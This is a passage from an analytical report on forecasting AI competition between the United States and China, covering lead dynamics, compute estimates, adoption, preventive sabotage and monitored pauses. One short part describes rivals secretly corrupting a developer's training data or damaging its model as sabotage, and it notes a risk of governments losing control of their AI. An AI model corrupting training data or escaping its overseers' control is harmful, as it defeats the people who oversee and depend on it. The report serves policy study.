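| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | about 14.5 years (both loops together) | 93% (both loops together) |
| Development flywheel alone | 2 | as above | as above |

The length of the head start had little effect on whether the lead would grow. With fast capital, lengthening it from 3 to 24 months raised the share of 100-fold outcomes from 46% to 62%, but the lead still eventually faded in 20% to 22% of runs. A longer head start made dominance arrive sooner in runs that were already heading toward it.

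These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for p, so they are not probabilities that dominance will happen. He drew p evenly from between −0.5 and 0.3 a year, which made research self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs, or roughly 2,500. Of those, 1,942 (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. The 5% figure is more relevant for a reader who thinks self-reinforcing research is unlikely.

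The ends of the range are also uncertain. Sytsma calculated the −0.5 by assuming that AI makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the gain survives copying. The result is the rate at which the gap would widen, whereas p has to measure how much that rate increases as the gap grows. The two match at only one gap size.

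At the other end, a p of 0.3 means that the technology gap takes about 2.3 years to halve. This is slow compared with diffusion between AI developers in Gan's model, where rivals close about 10% of the gap each month. That rate halves the gap in seven months and corresponds to a p of about 1.2. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because Sytsma's gap covers a whole economy's technology, and he based its rate partly on how quickly research knowledge becomes obsolete. But his simulations don't test what would happen if technology spread through the economy as fast as it spreads between AI developers.

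In a hypothetical case where β is 0.5, μ is 0.1 and r is 0.2, his formulas imply that the hardware loop makes the lead grow if p is below 0.5. The lead would grow at Sytsma's fastest rate of diffusion but not at Gan's. The development flywheel is harder to stop. If β and ρ are both 0.6 and q is 0.2, then even when p is 1.2, βρ is 0.36 and pq is only 0.24, so the lead still grows as long as hardware is plentiful. Nobody has good estimates of β or ρ, so Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1.

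The model therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline percentages suggest. A follower that quickly copies a rival's models may still not catch up economically, because it may deploy them less widely or have less hardware. Without self-reinforcing research, though, the lead rarely became extreme within 20 years. When a lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold by then, the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

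Several of the model's assumptions make dominance easier. It assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that people always keep control of it. It includes only two blocs, so third countries can't form alliances or supply the follower. The strength of each force stays constant, so a growing lead never stops growing. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. He also leaves out random shocks, so his model can't show how hard a growing lead would be to forecast.

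### What feedback does to forecasts

Adding luck to feedback fills that gap. The following example is this reference's own illustration:

dG = κG dt + σdW

G is the lead in months of progress, and κ is the strength of feedback minus the strength of diffusion, per month. Leads shrink when κ is negative, as in the earlier model, and grow when it is positive. The equation leaves out any lasting difference in research speed between the two sides, so only feedback, diffusion and luck affect the lead.

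After t months, the average lead is its starting value times e^(κt), and the variance of the lead is σ²(e^(2κt) − 1)/2κ. Positive feedback amplifies early random shocks as well as the starting lead. The table shows forecasts 24 months ahead for a starting lead of six months, with σ again set to 2.

| Feedback minus diffusion (κ) | Average lead (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Chance that today's leader is still ahead | Chance that either side leads by over two years |
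|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 50% | almost 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 55% | almost 0% |
| 0 | 6 | 9.8 | 73% | 3% |
| +0.05 | 20 | 20 | 84% | 43% |
| +0.1 | 66 | 49 | 91% | 84% |

When κ is −0.1, a forecaster can hardly tell who will be ahead, but she can be sure that nobody will be far ahead. When κ is +0.1, she can name the likely leader with 91% confidence, but the standard deviation of the lead is 49 months, about eleven times as large as when κ is −0.1. There is a 9% chance that the follower gets ahead through luck and then benefits from feedback.

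In practice she doesn't know κ. Suppose she thinks that +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely. She should then give a 42% chance that someone will lead by more than two years, and her expected Brier score is 0.24, almost as bad as for a coin flip. If she learned whether κ was positive or negative, her score would improve to 0.07 on average. But if she already knew that κ was either −0.1 or −0.3, learning the speed of diffusion would not help her, because a two-year lead is almost impossible in both cases.

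The sign of κ also matters more than its size for forecasting who leads. Learning the sign would improve her expected score by about 0.03, while learning whether κ was −0.1 or −0.3 would improve it by less than 0.001. These numbers depend on the values chosen, and real feedback would eventually weaken. But for forecasts of lasting dominance, uncertainty about whether leads grow or shrink may matter more than uncertainty about how fast capabilities spread.

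The short leads of recent years suggest that κ has been negative so far. They are weak evidence of what would happen once AI did most AI research, because the feedback would then be much stronger. A change of sign would also be hard to spot at first. If a lead started at six months, then three months later it would average 8.1 months if κ were +0.1 and 4.4 months if κ were −0.1, but luck would typically move the lead by three or four months in either case. After a year the averages would be 20 months and 2 months, which would be much easier to tell apart, but by then the follower might be much further behind.

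## Can power be forecast from computing capacity and use instead?

Computing capacity is a fairly good guide to which country will have the most capable AI over the next year or two. It is a much poorer guide to which country will be more powerful, because nobody knows how much national power a given amount of computing produces. Data on who uses AI could help, but so far these data conflict.

People who favor counting chips accept that models spread quickly. If every government can get a good model, having one gives no government an edge. Advantage then depends on how many copies each country can run, how much electricity and how many skilled people it has, and how well its companies and armed forces use AI. These things should change more slowly than model rankings, and a forecaster can measure most of them.

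Chips still matter after a model has spread. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, but the file is about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that running it takes at least eight high-end chips and that Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* bases its forecast on computing capacity. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, despite China's talent and infrastructure, because "it all comes down to compute". Anthropic also says that a shortage of computing power rather than talent holds Chinese developers back, though it competes with them and would gain from tighter export rules.

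### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how falling costs like these affect competition. In its model, a developer's budget buys more computing operations as chips get cheaper, and a given number of operations produces better performance as training methods improve.

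As training gets cheaper each year, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the biggest spenders get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates applied to a $100 million training run, the same result would cost about $2.2 million three years later, and many more developers could afford it. But a developer that still had $100 million could buy about 45 times as much effective computing as before, so it would reach the next capability before the others did.

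So capabilities can spread quickly without any change in who gets them first. This weakens the inference from fast diffusion to an unpredictable leader.

The leader can still lose its advantage. If performance hits a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits, followers catch up because the leader can't improve further. A leader that publishes its model's weights gives its capability to developers who couldn't have paid to train the model themselves. But in direct contests, such as trading or lawsuits, having even a slightly better model may bring most of the rewards. Leaders have also tended to raise their spending faster than others and to keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap.

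Pilz and colleagues didn't fit their conceptual model to data, but events since then have mostly been consistent with it. Pruet and colleagues observe that the developers who reached important thresholds first were those investing enormous computing resources, although better algorithms also brought very fast progress.

### How much computing do the United States and China have?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That is a ratio of about 7 to 1. An opinion column, Mint's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution*, gives shares of 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1. The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1.

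Estimates can differ this much partly because analysts can count chips by location, owner or user. Chips in American companies' data centres abroad count as American if analysts count by owner, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count as Chinese if they count by user. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's supply in November 2026. If Epoch's 10% covers only the other four fifths, China's full share is 12.5%, and the ratio falls to just under 6 to 1.

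Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.2 million more H100s from legal imports and its own factories. Its total was therefore about 1.9 million at the median, but could have been anywhere from 1.5 million to 2.8 million.

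Epoch based the estimate on indictments and news reports about missing chips, and on reports about sellers in China. The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of all smuggling, but thought the true share could be between 10% and 80%.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source, including rentals, and estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, was almost the same. This agreement is weak confirmation because the second estimate depends on an assumption that 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment. Starting from the same minimum of about 558,000 chips' worth of work, assuming 10% would give 5.6 million chips, and assuming 30% would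 give 1.9 million. ChinaTalk claims only to be within a factor of ten.

These errors are too small to change which country ranks first, but they matter more for estimating the size of its lead.

### What the ratio means in months

A simple calculation converts a ratio of computing into a time lag. Suppose capability depends only on effective computing, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. Suppose also that two countries use the same methods and that the leader always has R times as much computing as the follower. If effective computing grows by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln R/ln g years.

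| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Lag if effective computing triples each year | Lag if it grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mint | 5 to 1 | 18 months | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 7 to 1 | 21 months | 10 months |
| 80,000 Hours | 16 to 1 | 30 months | 14 months |

The growth rates are illustrative. Faster growth shortens the lag but leaves the same country ahead, as Pilz and colleagues' model predicts. With tenfold growth, raising the ratio from 7 to 16 lengthens the lag by only about four months, so a forecaster can tolerate quite large errors in counting chips.

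But China's best models are closer to America's than its computing capacity would imply. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that computing alone would put China about 13 months behind, roughly twice its actual lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and is equivalent to having four times as many chips. In the tenfold case above, four times as many chips would make up about seven months, which is consistent with closing half of a 13-month gap. These estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk's article builds on the Institute's work.

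So forecasting power from chip counts still requires forecasting diffusion. Chip counts predict who is ahead, but copying removes about half of the predicted lag, and the amount of copying can change quickly. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut the data distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99%, though Anthropic adds that the effect may not last.

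National totals of computing capacity also only weakly predict which developers will lead. As Epoch AI notes, the top laboratories don't use a lot of the world's AI computing capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of it at the end of 2025, but of these only Google has led Epoch's capability index since 2023. A forecaster can use computing capacity to choose between the United States and China with some confidence, but could not have identified OpenAI as a leader from chip ownership.

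### How quickly can the balance change?

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of all AI computing power is less than a year old. If China's share of new computing power fell from 10% to 5% for one year, its share of the total would fall from 10% to 7%.

The American share of new computing was roughly flat for three years and then jumped. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. A forecast that extended the flat trend at the end of 2024 would have been about ten percentage points too low for 2025.

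Policy could now shift the balance either way. The US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing than about 760 H100s provide. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule stops will delay the country's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. By that estimate, stopping half of it would delay China's computing growth by five or six months, though perhaps its model capability by less.

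Nobody knows how much rented computing the rule will stop. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, and a broad reading of that exemption could leave much of the rented computing untouched. The company running the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. China's supply also depends on US licensing decisions. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have added about as much computing as China already rented, but the US government returned the applications without acting on them.

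China's own chips are less likely to produce a surprise soon. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. A crisis over Taiwan could upset any forecast. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that almost all the computing behind leading models depends on a single Taiwanese chipmaker, and Epoch calculates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

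Better efficiency could also help a country with fewer chips. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer short of computing to use it more efficiently: invent better methods faster than the leaders, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. The last two can bring a follower close to the leader, but both depend on the leader having gone first. A follower that invented better methods and kept them secret could overtake the leader, and forecasters could not predict this by counting chips.

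Other resources favour China. It added more than 540 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If chips become plentiful and electricity becomes scarce, a forecast based on chips alone will favour the wrong country. But a country can't use spare electricity to train a model without chips, and Qian warns that many claims about China's advantages in AI confuse resources with useful capabilities.

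### Two theories of adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology first matters less than using it widely. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries but take decades to do so. The country whose ordinary firms adopt the technology gains most, and adoption depends on training many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.

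One of Ding's cases is the period from about 1870 to 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes America's rise to machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts. These methods spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods, and American schools trained the mechanical engineers who could apply them. If leadership in the newest science-based industries had determined the outcome, Germany would have been the stronger candidate, because it dominated synthetic dyes and much of the chemical industry.

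Ding's theory predicts that a six-month lead in AI models will matter little by itself. The advantage should gradually go to whichever country gets AI into more of its factories, hospitals and offices. If he is right, changes at the top of a leaderboard are almost useless for forecasting the balance of power 20 years later.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads and who benefits depend on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Costs tend to be lower when the technology is commercial. Organisational change is harder when an innovation alters what a force sees as its main job, or threatens the status of its leaders, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

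An expensive innovation that fits existing habits should favour rich, established powers. A cheap one that demands new habits should favour newcomers, because leading militaries find it hard to argue for change while they are ahead. AI could be either. Image recognition helps wealthy militaries do what they already do, whereas swarms of cheap drones might make their large ships and aircraft obsolete. Horowitz also considers the possibility that the best military AI will need so much computing that only the richest states can afford it. A forecaster therefore has to know which uses of AI will matter before she can use the theory to predict who will gain.

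### Do the adoption data fit?

In both theories, the maker of the best model doesn't necessarily lead in use, and the data from 2025 and 2026 are consistent with this. The data don't show which country is ahead in adoption.

Mozilla found that seven of the ten most-used models on the developer service OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. But according to the Linux Foundation, closed models accounted for 96% of revenue on the service between May and September 2025. The two figures cover different periods, so part of the contrast could be a change over time. Developers may also use cheap open models for routine work and pay for closed ones when quality matters.

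Revenue strongly suggests that the United States is ahead. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Revenue understates the use of Chinese models, though, because many people run them without paying the developer. ChinaTalk guesses that Chinese businesses use AI models through paid interfaces about 40% as much as American businesses do, and complains that companies in both countries disclose little about this use.

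Data on factory robots suggest the opposite answer. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's AI Index, says that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest reporting period, compared with 34,200 in the United States. We would expect this if China is good at spreading technology through manufacturing. But many industrial robots use little AI, and a country with more factories will install more robots however well it spreads technology.

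Ding's theory depends on how many ordinary firms have changed the way they work because of AI, and none of these measures shows that. Even perfect data for two years couldn't test the theory, because it describes changes over decades. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. The revenue figures are compatible with that, but a forecaster who started with the robot figures could argue the opposite.

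Evidence on armed forces is even thinner. Several of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed described adoption as the decisive factor, and one said the problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. These interviews support Horowitz's emphasis on organisations but don't show whether the Chinese or the American military is adapting faster.

### How much power does computing buy?

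Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI in February 2026, leave open how computing translates into national power. They don't know whether a country with ten times its rival's AI computing would make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and they warn that a country could also weaken itself by investing too much in the wrong kind of AI.

The connection between computing capacity and power has been weak so far. By one estimate, the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could in a single day produce several times the text of all the books ever written. This capacity has not yet changed the foundations of American power. The models may not be good enough, or people may not have learned to use them, much as factory owners first used electricity only to replace a central engine.

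The connection might also be abrupt. A tenfold advantage in computing may bring only moderate benefits if AI improves gradually as resources grow, but a small advantage could decide a contest if AI improves in jumps. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where some moves look good for several steps and then turn out to be traps. A planner who can look far enough ahead can set traps that a less far-sighted opponent can't see.

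Suppose each further step of planning takes three times as much computing. A side with ten times its rival's computing can then plan about two steps further ahead, say 12 steps instead of 10. If a trap closes at step 11, only the side with more computing can see it, and those two steps could win a battle. If the trap closes at step 8, both sides can see it, and the same tenfold lead in computing gives no advantage.

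Pruet and colleagues propose better measures, including National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and the time a government would need to redirect computing to national purposes in an emergency. A country with ten times as many chips as its rival might gain little from them in a short crisis if companies controlled the chips and the government needed months to take them over.

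These measures would improve the count, but we still wouldn't know the conversion rate from computing to power. That rate also affects how many powers there will be. If the capabilities that matter need far more computing than anyone has used so far, only the United States and perhaps China will reach them, and today's ratio will be very informative. If those capabilities need little computing, Pruet and colleagues warn, even small groups might develop destabilising military capabilities, and a count of national chip stocks wouldn't include those groups.

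## Do short leads and more rivals make governments' choices harder to predict?

More rivals probably make governments' choices harder to predict, though the evidence comes from older kinds of great-power competition. Short leads can make those choices harder or easier to predict. They give a government less reason to attack a rival that is ahead, but also less time to find out whether an attack is necessary. They also give governments a reason to slow the spread of AI, so a forecast of short leads can prompt governments to act in ways that help make the forecast wrong.

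### More governments, more pairs

During the Cold War, political scientists argued about whether a world with two great powers is safer than a world with several. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, Waltz (1964) favoured two. According to Wayman's summary of the argument in *Bipolarity and War*, leaders divide their attention and miscalculate more often when they have to watch several powers. Waltz (2000) adds that with more than two great powers, each depends on allies as well as on its own efforts, which makes competition more complicated.

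Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. When there are several powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, whereas two powers oppose each other in every dispute. Deutsch and Singer also expected leaders to divide their attention among more rivals, which would make an arms race with any one of them less likely.

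Two governments form one pair, and five form ten. Suppose each pair independently has a 10% chance of a serious miscalculation in a given year. The chance of at least one miscalculation is then 10% with two governments and 65% with five. If each of the five gives each rival a quarter as much attention, and this cuts the risk in each pair to 2.5%, the chance of at least one is still 22%. The risk in each pair would have to fall to about 1% for the overall risk with five governments to match the 10% risk with two.

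A forecaster who knew these probabilities would also do worse with five governments. Her expected Brier score for whether any miscalculation happens would rise from 0.09 to 0.23, or to 0.17 if divided attention helps. She would still have to work out which of the ten pairs was in danger of miscalculating. Her score would rise less if the pairs tended to miscalculate at the same time, for example because one new model alarmed every government.

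The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita doubted that the number of powers determines how uncertain leaders are. Five governments that have dealt with each other for decades may be better at predicting each other than two that have just acquired a new technology. Wayman criticises Bueno de Mesquita's statistical studies, but his doubt is reasonable for AI, because no government has much experience of how others behave when they fall behind in it.

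Wayman argues that the two sides of the older debate were partly describing different things. One is how far power is concentrated in two states, and the other is whether states form two hostile camps. He compared both with wars among the major powers between 1816 and 1965. In the twentieth century, concentrated power went with smaller wars, while two hostile camps went with more war. Only the first pattern held in the nineteenth century. These correlations come from a handful of states, so they are only a loose guide.

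The distinction still helps with AI. Dozens of governments can download a good open-weight model, but the United States and China have most of the computing capacity. Faster diffusion may therefore add many AI users without adding any great powers. It might also weaken the American and Chinese camps, if countries that can run good models themselves no longer need to choose a supplier from one of them.

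### Why a government might attack a rival's AI programme

A government may attack because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose two governments are in a dispute over something worth 100 to each of them. The stronger one expects to win 60 by fighting now but lose 10 in the war, so fighting is worth 50 to it. It expects to have to settle for 30 once its rival has a new technology. War would leave the rival with only 30, so the rival would rather promise the stronger government 50 than fight. But nobody can make the rival keep that promise once it has the technology, so the stronger government attacks. A binding deal would have left the rival better off and the attacker no worse off.

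The political scientist Robert Powell calls this a commitment problem. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who modelled the spread of new weapons, found that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. Fast diffusion should make a shift caused by AI less lasting, because the government that falls behind can expect to catch up. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if a state can observe a rival's build-up, its threat to attack may deter the rival from starting. War is more likely when the rival can hope to finish in secret.

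AI research may be easy to hide. Pruet and colleagues note that a small data centre could produce important advances that a rival has almost no way of detecting. They also expect AI to help governments discover each other's secrets, so it is unclear whether rivals will know more or less about each other than they do now.

Past cases give some idea of how often governments act on this motive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, but the Stuxnet computer worm did sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. A forecaster might conclude that governments consider preventive attacks more often than they carry them out, and are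 readier to use covert sabotage than bombs.

### Less to fear, but less time to decide

Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly level. The follower can try to cripple the leader's programme or wait. The follower loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI brings its benefits gradually, but an attack may look like the smaller loss if AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage.

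Diffusion changes this because the follower can catch up. In an invented example, the follower loses 30 if it attacks and 80 if the leader gains a decisive advantage.

| How AI brings advantages | Diffusion | Chance that the lead becomes decisive | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | Slow | 10% | 8 |
| Gradually | Fast | 2% | 1.6 |
| Abruptly | Slow | 60% | 48 |
| Abruptly | Fast | 45% | 36 |

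The follower should attack if it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 37.5%, since 0.375 × 80 = 30. Fast diffusion always reduces the follower's reason to attack, but in this example it never changes the decision. Whether a short lead is enough to be decisive matters more.

Even so, fast diffusion could make the decision harder to predict. Suppose an outside forecaster knows only that the follower's estimate of the chance is between 50% and 90%. She can be sure that the follower will attack. If faster diffusion lowers the range to between 20% and 60%, and every value in it is equally likely, the chance of an attack is 56%, which is close to even. If still faster diffusion lowers the range to between 0% and 30%, she can be sure that the follower will wait. Governments are hardest to predict when they are nearly indifferent between attacking and waiting, and faster diffusion can make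 them more or less indifferent.

The follower also needs time to check its information. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that a rival's project will be decisive, and then an intelligence source that is right 80% of the time reports that it will be. The follower's estimate should rise to 50%, which is enough to justify an attack in the example above. If it has time to consult an equally reliable, independent source, the second report has an even chance of contradicting the first and returning the estimate to 20%. Without that time, the follower attacks whenever it gets one alarming report, and half of those reports are false.

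Close rivals might have little time to check, because either could suddenly pull ahead. But fast diffusion could give them more time if the follower expects to copy an advance before the leader can make much use of it.

### Would a short lead make the leader rush?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of their own AI if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

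*Against racing to AGI* makes the opposing argument that a lead is worth less if rivals can soon erase it, so governments have less reason to take risks for it. Both effects can operate at once. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a government and an extra effort costs 5. With a long lead, the effort raises the government's chance of winning by only 2 percentage points, so it is worth 2 and not worth making. In a close race, the same effort might add 15 points and be worth 15.

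If fast diffusion cuts the value of winning to 40, the effort is still worth 6, and the government rushes. If the value falls to 20, the effort is worth only 3, and the government does not rush. So to predict whether a government will rush, a forecaster has to know what its leaders think they would gain by winning, as well as how long the lead would last. Leaders who believe that a few months' lead would be decisive will race even if they are wrong.

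### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage can stop governments from trying to dominate. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one government tries to build AI that would let it dominate, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. The rivals will therefore disable the project before it finishes, and a government that expects this will not start.

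Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly severe actions a rival could take. It would begin by spying on the developer, then might secretly corrupt its training data or damage its model, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. After that, it would use missiles, and then attack targets unrelated to AI. They think sabotage is fairly easy because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long, and would leave the project vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

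If they are right, fast diffusion matters less than it seems to, and government behaviour is easier to predict, because no government would openly bid for dominance, however long or short its lead. They apply the same reasoning to a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, arguing that China could see such a facility by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed.

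The main objection is that nobody knows which AI projects would trigger an attack. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but a training run that could lead to dominance may look much like one for a better commercial model. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to address this, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project complies with agreed limits. They also want governments to say in advance how they would respond. Without such measures, one government could attack a harmless project, or start a dangerous one believing that nobody would respond.

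More rivals would make this worse, because a single alarmed government is enough to cause an attack. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of judging a project intolerable, the chance that at least one does is 10% with one rival and 34% with four. More developers near the frontier would make an attack less effective, since disabling one American laboratory would do little to stop the United States if two others were a month behind it.

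Covert sabotage also makes forecasts hard to check. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so Hendrycks and colleagues think an attack on one would be easy to hide. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of sabotage in 2027 might never learn whether it happened.

### How long could an agreement to pause last?

Governments could also agree to a voluntary moratorium, but Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss this option because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Gan asks how much monitoring would remove that suspicion, and whether both sides would pay for it.

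In his game, two countries pause their capability research but continue safety research. Each gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Inspectors may discover a secret advance at any time, and are more likely to if the countries pay for more monitoring. If they discover it soon enough, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0.

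If a cheating country has a probability p of being discovered in time, its expected payoff is 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p). Complying gives it 2.5, so cheating is no better if p is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, so inspectors have 12 months to discover cheating. Monitoring that gives them a 32% chance of doing so lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so both are willing to accept the monitoring.

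The time inspectors have to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on. Neither country's AI improves, but in the model their computing power still doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more of it to use. Inspectors must then work faster to have the same chance of detecting the cheating in time, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Less than the gain of 1.5? |
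|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the follower needs 6.89 months to catch up, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, no amount of monitoring is both enough to deter cheating and worth its cost. By comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year pause.

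The end of the agreement could make governments easier to predict. Both countries might race at any point, because neither wants to pause alone. Until month 18.9 they might also cooperate, and the game doesn't determine which will happen. After that, a race is the only outcome the game allows, so a forecaster who had given cooperation a 50% chance could give it almost none.

But the date is very uncertain. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start. If computing doubles every three months instead of six, the limit falls to month 10.9. A delay of two months before the other country can restart has the same effect. If both countries commit to equal safety research, and inspectors can verify it, the limit rises to month 25.5. Gan presents these dates as results of chosen values rather than estimates of how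 long a treaty would last.

The prospects for an agreement also depend on why a lead is short, so they can differ greatly between two rivals with the same lag. If a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying, cooperation can last until month 18.9. With 61% the limit is month 8.0, with 41% it is month 2.5, and with no copying the agreement can't start.

Countries at the same level have no lead to erase, so Gan asks how far ahead one would have to get to win. If a six-month lead is enough, an agreement between them can never start. If winning takes a 12-month lead, cooperation can last until month 12.4. Fast diffusion that brings rivals level could therefore make a pause harder to sustain, unless it also makes short leads less useful.

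Some of the model's assumptions favour cooperation. The amount of monitoring that deters cheating still misses 68% of secret advances, because it only has to make cheating not worth the risk, and few governments would feel safe with that. Cutting the share missed to 10% would cost 5.2 per country at the start, far more than the 1.5 that cooperation is worth. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

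Gan also assumes that the follower succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen level, which may make cheating look more attractive than it is. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning passes that level, but the leader restarts after a 36-month pause and still reaches the final milestone first. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. If governments thought that only the final winner mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

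### Governments also choose how fast AI spreads

Governments influence diffusion as well as respond to it. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted quickly. They would have to stop Chinese developers from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. The lead would then grow, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments, which lead to better methods, and can increasingly use their own AI to do the research.

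Other estimates partly support the low end of that range. Based on the figures given earlier, computing alone would put China about 13 months behind. But the gap would take time to grow. In the constant-speed model of catching up, halving diffusion in May 2026, when the paper appeared, would widen a six-month lead to about 10 months by January 2028. A two-year lead would require much stronger restrictions or a large acceleration in American research.

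US policy has since moved in the direction Anthropic wanted. In May, export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A bill to change this had passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 but had not passed the Senate. The warning about distillation followed in September, and the rule on foreign data centres in November. A forecaster who assumed in May that the rules would stay the same would have been wrong within six months.

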